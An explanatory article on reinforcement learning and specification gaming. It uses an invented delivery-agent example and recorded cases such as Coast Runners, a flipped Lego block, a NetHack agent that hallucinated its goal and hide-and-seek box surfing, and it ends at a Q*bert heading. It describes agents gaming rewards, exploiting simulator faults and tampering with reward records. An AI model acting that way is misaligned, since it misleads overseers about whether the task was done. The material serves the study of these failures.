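# Unexpected solutions found by reinforcement-learning agents, and why an agent might wait beside a guard

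## Reward, policies, trajectories and the guard example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated building, and receives a number, the reward, that scores what has just happened. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high total reward become more likely. Researchers have used this method to build programs that beat the best human players at Go and others that control the plasma in a fusion reactor. Many agents have also reached high scores in ways nobody had planned. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, many of them about reinforcement-learning agents.

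An invented example shows how such a route can arise. An agent with a delivery to make stands beside a guard until a nearby attacker has gone. The agent looks cautious, but its reward has no term for safety. Explaining its behaviour requires about half a dozen technical terms.

### States, actions and policies

Dharna and colleagues explain reinforcement learning with a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for actions that bring it closer to the goal, such as placing the mug in the sink, and negative reward for breaking the mug. Nobody shows it the right movements. In supervised learning, a program studies examples labeled with the correct answer. The dissertation *Neural and Tensor Networks in the Study of Quantum Annealing Processors* (2026) points out that a reinforcement-learning agent has no such answers. The agent must find by trial and error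 which actions lead to high reward in the long run, and it must keep trying new actions while still using those that have earned reward before.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form of the process, which runs in steps. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state, meaning its current situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a next state, with odds that depend on the current state and the action, and returns an immediate reward. Researchers call this a Markov decision process. It has five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the odds of moving from one state to another, the rule that assigns rewards, and a discount factor (explained below). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the odds of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A state therefore has to contain everything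 from the past that still matters.

The agent does not start out knowing the probabilities of moving between states or the rule that sets the reward. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes both as belonging only to the environment. The agent has only its experience of which state followed and what reward came with it.

A policy is the rule that picks the agent's actions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines it as a mapping from states to actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing its numbers.

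Running a policy in an environment produces a trajectory, the ordered record of states, actions and rewards. Many tasks have a natural end, such as checkmate or a completed delivery. A run that ends in such a terminal state is called an episode, and the environment then resets.

### Return and the discount factor

Reward belongs to a single step. The quantity that the agent is supposed to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

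G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the first step, r₂ is the reward on the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 10 counts as 10 on the first step, 9.5 on the second, and about 3.8 on the twentieth. If γ were 0, only the first reward would count, and if it were 1, delay would not reduce a reward at all.

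Designers have more than one reason to discount. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the factor as the value of time. Discounting also has a mathematical use, because in a task without an end the plain sum of rewards may grow without limit, and a factor below 1 keeps it finite. For example, a reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 20 when γ is 0.95. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that an outside observer may stop at any moment, as a passenger might stop a self-driving car. It notes that if the chance of a stop is the same at every step whatever the agent does, the problem reduces to an ordinary one with a discount factor. Under a constant 5% chance of interruption, each further step leaves a reward only 95% as likely to arrive.

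Most environments involve chance, so the same policy can produce a high return in one episode and none in the next. The usual objective is therefore the expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. The policy with the highest expected return can still fail in a large share of its episodes.

### The guard example

The guard example is a constructed case. It reports no experiment, and its numbers are round ones that keep the arithmetic easy.

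An agent has to carry a parcel to a door three steps away. It begins beside a guard, with an attacker present. There it has two possible actions, to wait or to set out. Once it sets out, it walks to the door without stopping or turning back.

| Part of the set-up | Value |
|---|---|
| Delivery at the door | pays 10 and ends the episode |
| Injury | pays 0 and ends the episode |
| Any other step | pays 0 |
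| Chance of injury beside the guard | none |
| Chance of injury on each step in the open, attacker present | 20% |
| Chance of injury in the open, attacker gone | none |
| Chance that the attacker leaves, after each step of waiting | 25% |
| Discount factor | 0.95 |

An attacker who is present when the agent sets out stays for the whole crossing, so each of the three steps carries the 20% chance, including the one that reaches the door. An attacker who leaves does not come back.

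The state needs to contain only two facts: where the agent is, and whether the attacker is present. It doesn't need to include how long the agent has waited, because the chance that the attacker leaves is 25% at every step of waiting. The reward rule has to take account of where each step leads, because the same action from the same state can earn different rewards. For example, the last step of a dangerous crossing gives a reward of 10 if the agent gets through the door and 0 if the attacker strikes first.

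The injury works much like the interruptions that Tennenholtz and colleagues studied, where a stopped agent enters a terminal state that yields no reward. In their setting, each piece of bad conduct adds to a hidden total, and the chance that the observer stops the agent rises with that total. The guard example is simpler because the attacker has a fixed 20% chance of injuring the agent at every exposed step.

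The agent makes choices only beside the guard, so a deterministic policy specifies just two actions, one for when the attacker is present and one for after the attacker has gone. The agent starts training without the 20% and 25% figures, and its designers need not have calculated whether waiting is the better action while the attacker is present.

### One trajectory

Suppose the agent waits, the attacker stays, the agent waits again, the attacker leaves, and the agent crosses. This trajectory has five steps. The last column shows the return from each step onward.

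| Step | State | Action | Reward | Return from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beside the guard, attacker present | Wait | 0 | 8.15 |
| 2 | Beside the guard, attacker present | Wait | 0 | 8.57 |
| 3 | Beside the guard, attacker gone | Set out | 0 | 9.03 |
| 4 | One step out, attacker gone | Walk on | 0 | 9.50 |
| 5 | Two steps out, attacker gone | Walk on to the door | 10 | 10.00 |

The last column is easiest to work out from the bottom. The return from any step is the reward on that step plus 0.95 times the return from the next one, so the whole episode has a return of 10 × 0.95⁴, or about 8.15. An agent that always waits for the attacker to leave, and then goes, would produce this trajectory in 18.75% of its episodes, because the attacker has a 75% chance of staying after the first wait and then a 25% chance of leaving after the second.

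The reward column contains four zeros and a ten. No entry refers to the guard or the attacker, and none rewards the agent for staying unhurt. The agent received 0 for each of the two steps it spent waiting, the same as for each of its first two steps of walking.

In a different episode, the agent sets out at once and the attacker hurts it on the second step. The rewards are 0 and 0, so the injury is recorded as the same number as a quiet moment beside the guard. Someone who saw only the rewards from the two episodes could tell that one ended in a delivery and the other did not, but could not tell that the agent had been hurt.

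### How training uses a trajectory

REINFORCE is one of the simplest algorithms for turning trajectories into a better policy. The agents in *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) learned by it, each with a small neural network of two hidden layers. For every action in a trajectory, the algorithm takes the return from that step on and subtracts a baseline, which is a learned estimate of the return to expect from that state. It then changes the network's parameters in proportion to

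(G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where G is the return from that step, b is the baseline, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to shift the parameters so as to raise the logarithm of that probability, and with it the probability itself. If the return beat the baseline, the action becomes more likely in that state. If the return fell short, the action becomes less likely.

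Suppose the baseline for "beside the guard, attacker present" is 5 early in training. In the trajectory above, the first wait has a return of 8.15, which is 3.15 above the baseline, so waiting becomes more likely. In the episode that ended in injury, setting out has a return of 0, which is 5 below the baseline, so setting out becomes less likely.

But an agent can also set out at once, with the attacker present, and get through. It then delivers on its third step, with a return of 9.03. That is 4.03 above the baseline, so this episode makes setting out more likely, although the agent ran a 20% risk of injury on every step. Single episodes can change the policy in opposite directions, but the average over a great many determines where it settles, so the agent has to meet the attacker often, with bad results as well as good ones, before its behaviour becomes steady.

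The update gives waiting credit for a reward that arrives several steps later. Dharna and colleagues explain that an action's credit depends on the reward that accumulates during the rest of the run. In their example, a simulated walking robot may walk well for ten seconds, then fall and thrash about on the ground, gathering penalties for wasted energy. Those penalties count against the good steps that came before. Designers therefore often end the episode as soon as the robot's torso drops below a set height, so that penalties after the fall don't lower the score for the earlier walking.

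The longer the gap between an action and its reward, the harder it is to work out which actions deserve the credit. This is called the credit assignment problem. In the video game Pokémon Red, according to Dharna and colleagues, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it receives a significant reward. In the guard example, it takes only a handful. Even so, the formula contains only a state, an action and a return. It has no term for why the agent acted, so it would strengthen the habit of waiting just as much if the first waits were accidental, as they probably are at the start of training.

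### A score and an environment, but no route

In the guard example, the designers would have to write down everything in the set-up table, but they would not have to write "wait until the attacker has gone". This is normal in reinforcement learning and is most of its appeal. For many tasks, people can recognise and score a good result without being able to list the movements that lead to it. If they could list the movements, they could program them directly or train on worked examples.

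Designers can try to steer the agent with extra rewards along the way. However, a bonus for every completed step towards the door would reward the agent for setting out even in some episodes where it never arrives. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, warn that such intermediate rewards can change which policy is best. They use "task specification" broadly, to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward.

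The broad sense is the right one here. Dharna and colleagues also conclude from a boat-racing game that predicting what an agent will learn requires examining the reward and the whole environment together. In the guard example, each wait gives the agent a chance of crossing safely because the attacker has a 25% chance of leaving, but if that chance were zero, waiting would only cause delay. The reward rule is the same in both versions, so a designer who read only that rule would find no difference between them.

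The reward rule and the discount factor together make up the stated objective, which is what the designers wrote down for the agent to maximise. Whether waiting would count as a fault depends instead on what the designers wanted. One designer might want the parcel delivered fast and regard a damaged robot as a normal expense, while another might care much more about the robot than the parcel. Both could write down 10 points for a delivery and 0 for everything else, and the agent would train on the same numbers.

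## What makes a solution unexpected, and when it is a fault

An unexpected solution is a policy that scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not anticipate. It may be welcome or a fault, depending on whether it achieves what they wanted. We can't tell from the agent's score alone whether waiting beside the guard is a fault, because designers with different aims can choose the same reward values.

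Faults do not have to be unexpected either. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a simulated cleaning task in which the experimenters deliberately put a gap between the reward and the real goal to measure how well a remedy works. An agent that exploits this gap does what the experimenters predicted but still fails to achieve the real goal.

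### From Move 37 to the flipped Lego block

Krakovna and colleagues, writing for the AI company DeepMind, define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum ordered by how correctly the designers specified the task. They put a move in the board game Go at the desirable end and a robot arm turning a Lego block upside down at the undesirable end.

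AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played the move in 2016, as the 37th of the second game in its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Dharna and colleagues include recollections from two people who worked on the program. David Silver, who was at the match in Seoul, explains that players learn from a young age to make this type of move, a "shoulder hit", only on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and some players thought the operator had misplaced the stone. Marc Lanctot watched from DeepMind's London office, where a colleague who was explaining the match paused, taken aback. For the next hour or two, the people in the room were unsure how the game would unfold.

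AlphaGo won. Silver credits Move 37 with a large part in the victory, although one win cannot show how much a single move contributed. Professionals have since adopted ideas from the program, and Lanctot points to a 2023 paper which found that human play had improved. Skilled observers knew at once that the move was unexpected, but for the first hour or two they could not have said where on the spectrum it belonged, because they did not yet know that it was good. The stated objective in Go is to win, which is also what the designers wanted, so a high score and a good outcome were the same thing.

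In the Lego task, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the block raises its bottom face, but so does turning it upside down on the table. The agent flipped the red block over instead of learning the harder task of lifting and placing it. Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller reward would have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Any person would take these conditions for granted, so they are easy to leave out.

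Krakovna and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to tell good solutions from bad ones. One reason is that the judgment depends on what the designers want. Researchers testing only whether an algorithm can maximise a given reward may count the flipped block as a success, since the agent found a new way to score, but someone who wants stacked blocks will count it as a failure. A harmless reward can also become harmful as algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses.

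### Coast Runners and potential-based shaping

The best-known case of specification gaming comes from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe how their team trained an agent to play it. Most people understand the goal of the game as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

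The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could drive in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than human players', and higher than was possible by completing the course normally. More training on the same score would therefore not have taught the agent to finish the course.

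Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward (an extra reward for steps towards a goal), while OpenAI describes them as the game's own score. Either way, the points were meant to represent progress, but the agent could collect them repeatedly without making progress.

Shaping does not have to change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form that leaves the best policies alone. The designer gives every state a number called its potential, Φ, which might measure closeness to the goal. For a step from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

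F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains extra reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses it when it moves back. In the guard example, suppose the potential is 0 beside the guard, 3 one step out and 6 two steps out. The potential is also 0 at the door and after an injury, because both end the episode. With γ at 0.95, a successful crossing brings extra rewards of 2.85, 2.70 and −6. After discounting, these total 2.85 + 2.565 − 5.415 = 0. An agent injured on its second step gains 2.85 and then loses 3, which discounting reduces to 2.85, so its total is also zero. The extra rewards give the agent earlier feedback on its progress, but it cannot increase its total reward by collecting them.

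For any potential, the intermediate terms cancel in the same way over a whole run, leaving only minus the potential of the starting state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that the value of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that no later step can take back the potential of a state that ends the episode, so the designer has to set that potential to zero.

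*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common summary of the theorem, that an agent earns no shaping reward by going round a loop. Individual steps in a loop can earn some, but the theorem guarantees that no choice of policy can raise the discounted total. Conversely, unless the designer knows more about the environment or its rewards, no other kind of shaping based on steps between states is sure to preserve the best policies. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular game, but somebody has to check. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known faults in earlier shaping schemes to bonuses that lacked this guarantee. The scoring in Coast Runners also had no term that took points back when the boat returned to where it had been.

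### When two reward functions are hackable

The boat's score and the designers' goal came apart in one game. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask the general question of when this can happen. They compare two reward functions: a proxy, which the agent trains on, and a true reward, which expresses what the designers want. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its average return under the other. The two are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

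J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy assigns 1 to the attic and 0 to the other rooms, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. The owner ranks these outcomes the other way, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards the attic and bedroom equally but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists. Small differences in value can matter too. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to every room is not hackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable,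 because it gives the attic and bedroom together a higher score than the kitchen alone, though they are worth less to the owner.

These proxies are safe only if the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it. Suppose the robot may also act at random, and the proxy leaves out only the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on both. Switching from the kitchen robot to the attic robot raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so allowing random behavior makes this proxy hackable.

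The main theorem is that this happens almost everywhere. If the set contains all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies in the same order or when one of them gives every policy the same value. Average return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state times how often the policy does so, with later visits discounted. Each reward function therefore has one fixed direction of increase in the space of visit counts. If two reward functions have different directions and the policy can change slightly in any direction, some small change raises the return on one and lowers it on the other. The result still holds if the set is restricted to policies that score nearly as well as the best. For a finite set, such as the deterministic policies in a small environment, Skalse and colleagues prove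 that safe proxies other than these trivial ones do exist.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair need not lead to any hacking. This limits what a designer can conclude from the result, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, summarises as meaning that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. Their definition counts every reversal, however small, including those that would never occur in training. It is also symmetric, so a policy with a low proxy score and an excellent true result counts against the proxy. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They call the definition "arguably too strict", and suggest ignoring reversals below a set size or weighting them by how likely they are to occur in training.

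### Later definitions: worse than what?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a narrower test in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that designers usually imagine a range of ordinary behaviour and choose a reward that works for it. The definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy, which rules out proxies that were never sensible. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves a lower true reward than the base policy, so a mediocre result that still beats the base policy does not count.

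One of the five environments Laidlaw and colleagues tested is a traffic simulator with some self-driving cars among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the total time everyone spends commuting, made negative. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the self-driving cars were trained on speed alone, they blocked the highway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. The true reward also fell below the base policy's level in the other four environments.

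*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and calls it less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. It fits ordinary usage better, but whether a behavior counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of base policy. In Coast Runners, human players are a natural base policy, and the circling boat does worse than they do because it never finishes the race. If the base policy were random steering, and that never finished a race either, the true reward would never vary. There would then be no correlation to measure, and the circling boat would do no worse than the base policy.

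Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare having an agent with having none. They call the value of having no agent the baseline value, and anything below it detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase may fall below the baseline without causing a catastrophe, so they add a much lower reference point, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. How catastrophic a result is depends on how far it has fallen from the baseline towards that point. The boat in the lagoon would be unlikely to count as catastrophic, since the only loss was a race in a video game.

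### Four kinds of failure

Researchers use "reward hacking" for a wide range of behaviour. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking, then lists it as one of six kinds of reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the term covers separate mechanisms and that their frequencies should not be combined into a single rate. Four kinds matter for the guard example because each needs a different fix.

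| Kind of failure | A form it could take in the guard example | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming through the reward | The reward pays for staying alive, and the agent never delivers | The reward |
| Exploiting a simulator fault | The agent waits because attackers freeze near guards, but only in the simulator | The simulator |
| Reward tampering | The agent alters the delivery log so that it shows a parcel at the door | The system that records reward |
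| Goal misgeneralisation | The agent goes to stand beside guards in a new building that has no attackers | The range of training situations |

Krakovna and colleagues treat simulator faults as a form of specification gaming, since the choice of environment is part of the task specification. For instance, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They see the underlying problem as designers making a false assumption about the world, which can also happen outside a simulator. Dharna and colleagues discuss flawed rewards and flawed environments separately but call the boundary between them fuzzy.

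Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, for example by altering a sensor or the computer memory that stores the score. Skalse and colleagues regard it as a special case of reward hacking, but say the border with other kinds is imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects. Krakovna and colleagues give a borderline example of a traffic system that is supposed to satisfy its users but might nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

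In goal misgeneralisation, an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Suppose the delivery agent trained only in buildings with an attacker near the entrance, where it stood beside the guard before nearly every successful delivery. In a building without attackers, it might still look for a guard and stay with him. It would then score poorly on the reward it was trained on, whereas in specification gaming the score stays high while the outcome is poor. An observer can therefore tell the two apart by continuing to measure the original reward in the new building.

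### Four versions of the guard example

In the original version, with the odds in the set-up table, waiting for the attacker to leave has an average return of 7.46, compared with 4.62 for setting out at once, so the agent has found the better of the two policies. The solution is unexpected if the designers did not think of it. It is also good if they wanted reliable deliveries and could accept some delay, in which case it belongs near the Move 37 end of the spectrum.

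Now suppose that the designers worry about injuries and add a bonus b for every step on which the agent is alive. The attacker has already gone, so nothing prevents a safe crossing. An agent that stays beside the guard for ever collects b on every step, and with a discount factor of 0.95 those bonuses are worth 20b. An agent that sets out delivers on its third step, for a return of 9.03, and collects three bonuses worth b + 0.95b + 0.9025b, or about 2.85b. Staying is better when

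20b > 9.03 + 2.85b

which holds once b exceeds about 0.53. Seen from one step earlier, discounting reduces the two sides to 19b and 8.57 + 2.71b, and the threshold stays where it was. Staying for a while and then delivering gives a weighted average of the two returns, so above the threshold the agent never delivers at all.

| Bonus per step | Stay for ever | Deliver now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 9.31 |
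| 0.5 | 10.00 | 10.45 |
| 0.6 | 12.00 | 10.74 |
| 1.0 | 20.00 | 11.88 |

A bonus of 0.6 looks small beside a delivery worth 10, but the agent can keep collecting it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also warns that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer runs or a delayed ending. To make this bonus safe under potential-based shaping, the designers would have to add a reward of 20b when the episode ends, to make up for the later bonuses the agent gives up. They would have to add it after an injury as well as after a delivery, so the bonus would no longer encourage the agent to stay alive. Shaping that preserves the best policy cannot make that policy more cautious, so designers who want more caution have to change the objective and accept that the best policy may change too.

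In another version, the agent again waits and then delivers, but it is safe beside the guard only because a simulator fault disables any attacker who comes near a guard. The actions and rewards could be the same at every step as in the original version. Nothing is wrong under the definition by Skalse and colleagues either, as long as both reward functions apply to the simulator, because the definition compares two rewards within one environment. The fault would appear in a real building, where waiting would bring a lower average return than setting out at once if attackers struck beside the guard as often as in the open.

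Finally, suppose that the agent's waiting keeps the guard from his work. The parcel still arrives, and the stated objective has no term for the guard's time. Let each step of waiting reduce the value to the designers by g, before discounting. An agent that waits for the attacker to leave takes up an average of about 3.48 discounted steps of the guard's time, so its true value is 7.46 − 3.48g. An agent that sets out at once does not hold him up, so its true value is still 4.62. Once g exceeds about 0.81, the designers would prefer the agent to set out at once, but waiting still scores higher on the stated objective.

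If the base policy is a courier who walks straight to the door, this is also reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. The stated and true rewards agree on everything that courier does, because it never waits. They differ only when an agent waits, which the designers had no reason to anticipate. Marklund and colleagues use a higher threshold. If having no agent is worth 0, with no deliveries and an undisturbed guard, the waiting agent becomes detrimental only when g exceeds about 2.14. When g is between 0.81 and 2.14, the designers would be right to complain about the agent but also to keep using it if they had no better one.

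### Is the surprise only in the designer's mind?

One objection to calling a solution "unexpected" is that the word describes the designer's expectations and nothing in the agent. The REINFORCE update has no term for what anybody expected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly states that the policy optimises the reward the designers implemented, regardless of what they had in mind. Expectations also change. A designer who has read about Coast Runners will look for targets that reappear, and would no longer be surprised by the same circling policy.

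The objection is correct about the word "unexpected", so anyone who calls a solution unexpected should specify who did not expect it, and when. But whether the solution is a fault depends on what the designers intended, which is different from what they imagined. The team that trained the boat intended it to finish the race, and they could intend that without picturing a lagoon.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is a full description of what the designer wants, the design specification is the objective the designer builds in to express that ideal, and the revealed specification is what the system does. The design specification can differ from the ideal one without anyone noticing, though a very imaginative designer might notice the difference before training begins.

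This reply works well for the boat and the Lego block, where the designers could have said beforehand what they wanted, but less well for the guard's time. Krakovna and colleagues observe that many mistaken assumptions concern details that never occurred to the designer. Marklund and colleagues assume that a designer could write down all their preferences, given enough time, and is uncertain only about what the finished description would contain. On that assumption, the designer's preferences determined all along how much the guard's time mattered. In practice, the designers may form a view only after seeing the agent keep him waiting, and they may disagree.

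Some researchers have tried to build this uncertainty into the agent. Rudner and Toner describe inverse reward design, in which the system treats its stated objective as one piece of evidence about what is good. They report that this makes systems more risk-averse and more likely to seek correction, because the systems no longer act with full confidence in unfamiliar situations. For the delivery agent, a reward with no term for the guard would then be only weak evidence that his time doesn't matter.

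## Recorded cases: gaps in the reward, the simulator and the measurement

The guard example is invented, but researchers have recorded many real systems that scored well in ways nobody had planned. In each case, the designers had made a false assumption. Some assumed that only the behaviour they wanted would earn the reward, as with the flipped Lego block and the circling boat in Coast Runners. Others assumed that their simulator ruled out a particular move, or that a measurement, such as a camera view or an automated test, would show whether the agent had done the task. The cases below run from 2017, when most agents played games or moved simulated robots, to 2026, when many write software.

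### An agent that hallucinated its goal

In the video game NetHack, the player explores a newly generated dungeon in each game. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents on several tasks in the game. The hardest task gave the agent a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. The researchers expected a successful agent to fight its way down.

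An agent that starts with random actions almost never gets that far, so nearly every episode has a return of 0 and training has nothing to reinforce. The Motif method adds a second reward. Llama 2, a language model, read pairs of short messages from earlier games, such as "The door opens", and chose the one that suggested better play. The researchers then trained a reward function to match those choices. The agent maximised a weighted sum:

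r = α₁ × (reward for messages) + α₂ × (reward for the oracle)

Here α₁ and α₂ set how much each reward counts. The messages came from about 10,000 games played by earlier agents, each trained for up to 1 billion steps. To stop the new agent from fixating on one event, the researchers reduced the reward for a message each time it recurred in an episode.

With both rewards, the agent completed the oracle task in about 30% of attempts. Nobody had previously reported meaningful progress on it without showing the agent human play. But the researchers found that the agent almost never went past the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold, ate the corpse and went to find another monster. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent stayed near the second monster without attacking,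 even when attacked, until the monster looked like the oracle. The program checks only whether a nearby character appears to be the oracle, so it marked the task complete. One could also call this a faulty measurement, because the check relied on the same display that the hallucination had changed.

Agents trained only on the oracle reward did not find this route, although it would have earned them the reward. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the message reward gave the agent the abilities it needed. Agents trained on the message reward alone killed more monsters, lived longer and played more like people than agents trained on the game's own score. The researchers call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that are harmless separately can produce a fault when added together, so testing each reward on its own would have missed it.

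The researchers then changed the task so that success counted only when the agent was not hallucinating. The method still performed well, though it succeeded less often. In a separate experiment, they reworded the instructions to Llama 2 while keeping nearly the same meaning, and the agent trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon to find the real oracle. The method therefore did not inevitably lead to the hallucination route, but nobody could have predicted from the two sets of instructions which one would.

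### Goblins and a "nerdy" persona

A more recent gap in a reward affected ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat program. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises an explanation that OpenAI published in April 2026. The company wanted its models to have more personality, so it built a reward model (a program that scores text) to favour a "nerdy" persona. The reward model scored answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures higher than similar answers without them, so the models trained on these scores learned to mention such creatures.

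OpenAI had presumably expected the persona to show in the tone of an answer, but the reward model had learned to favour one feature that went with it. The fault then spread because OpenAI used the models' answers to fine-tune new models. A small preference can grow quickly in such a loop. In a hypothetical case where 1% of answers mention a goblin at first and each round of training multiplies the odds by 1.5, about 7% would mention one after five rounds and about 37% after ten.

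Rogero gives no training figures and does not report how OpenAI fixed the problem. Correcting the reward model alone would not have been enough, since later models had already learned from the earlier answers. This is weaker evidence than the NetHack case because it is a company's account of its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the training to check it.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-documented surprises from a simulator came from a game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a space with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. On each step, every hider received a reward of 1 if the whole team was out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each episode, no agent received a reward and the seekers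 could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they received no direct reward for doing so.

| Strategy | Team | Episodes of training before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building a shelter from locked boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing into the shelter by a ramp | Seekers | About 100 million |
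| Locking the ramps at the edge of the area | Hiders | About 110 million |
| "Surfing" on a box to the shelter | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | After surfing appeared |

The counts are approximate. In a separate comparison, Baker and colleagues report that their standard set-up took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach the locked ramps.

The OpenAI team had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage, since the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator applied that force even when the agent was off the ground. An agent holding on to the box beneath it could therefore move the box along with itself, which a person standing on a crate cannot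 do. OpenAI says it did not know its environment supported some of the strategies.

Baker and colleagues first present box surfing as one of six strategies that show how competition drives agents to learn, and later in the same paper list it among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. Both descriptions are reasonable. The researchers wanted to know whether simple rules and competition could produce new strategies, and surfing counts as a success for that purpose. But anyone moving the policy to real robots would have to remove the surfing behavior.

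According to the trade publication Packt Hub, hiders also pushed ramps out of the play area by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects. Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at a particular angle and launched themselves into the air. In rare cases, when nothing penalised agents for leaving, hiders picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly. In the published version of the game, agents received a reward of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. The designers left box surfing in, and the hiders countered it by locking all the boxes.

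The number of strategies that emerged depended on how varied the simulator was. All six emerged with random walls, even when each team had only one agent, but only two emerged with no walls and one agent per team. A designer who had tested the same reward in this simpler version would have seen no ramp use or surfing.

A variant of the game shows that agents may keep a strategy even when researchers block one way of carrying it out. The researchers scattered food in the middle of the area, rewarded the seekers for eating it and gave the hiders the opposite reward. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders were instead using the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The hiders' penalty for going near the walls applied only after the preparation time. When the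 researchers applied it during preparation as well, the hiders still learned to trap the seekers, using a long box to push them from a distance, though this took about twice as much experience.

The evidence for the hide-and-seek case is strong by the standards of this subject. ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference, accepted the paper as a poster. The researchers ran the main experiment three times and released the environments and the code for building them.

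### A bug in Q*bert, found by evolution

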